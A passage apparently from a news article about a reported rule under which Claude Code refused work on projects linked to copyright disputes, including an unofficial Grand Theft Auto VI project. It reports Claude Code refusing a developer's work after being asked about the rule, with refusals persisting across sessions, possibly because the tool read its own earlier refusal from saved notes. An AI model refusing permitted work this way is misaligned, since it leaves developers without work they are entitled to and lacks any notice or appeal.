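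It is also unclear how the rule works. The owner said Claude Code kept doing the work after the instruction supposedly arrived, and refused only after they asked it whether the rule affected their projects. The refusals then continued in new sessions. Another user suggested that the project's saved notes or change history had preserved the first refusal. If so, Claude Code may have refused some of the work because it read its own earlier answer.

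Unlike a takedown notice, such a rule can prevent an infringing copy from being made. But a developer whose work it blocks gets no published notice naming the work and its claimed owner, and has no legal right to have the decision reversed after a fixed period. The developer can only appeal to the company or use another tool. A rule in Claude Code would not have prevented Claw Code, because Jin used OpenAI's Codex.

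The reported rule also did not stop at least one developer from using Claude on an unofficial version of *Grand Theft Auto VI*. 松本 says that the developer of Foxhound, a project based on VIctory, wrote on 27 November that they had used up the weekly Claude allowance their employer provided. Three days later the employer disabled the developer's access to Claude Code. By 1 December another Reddit user had given them a subscription.
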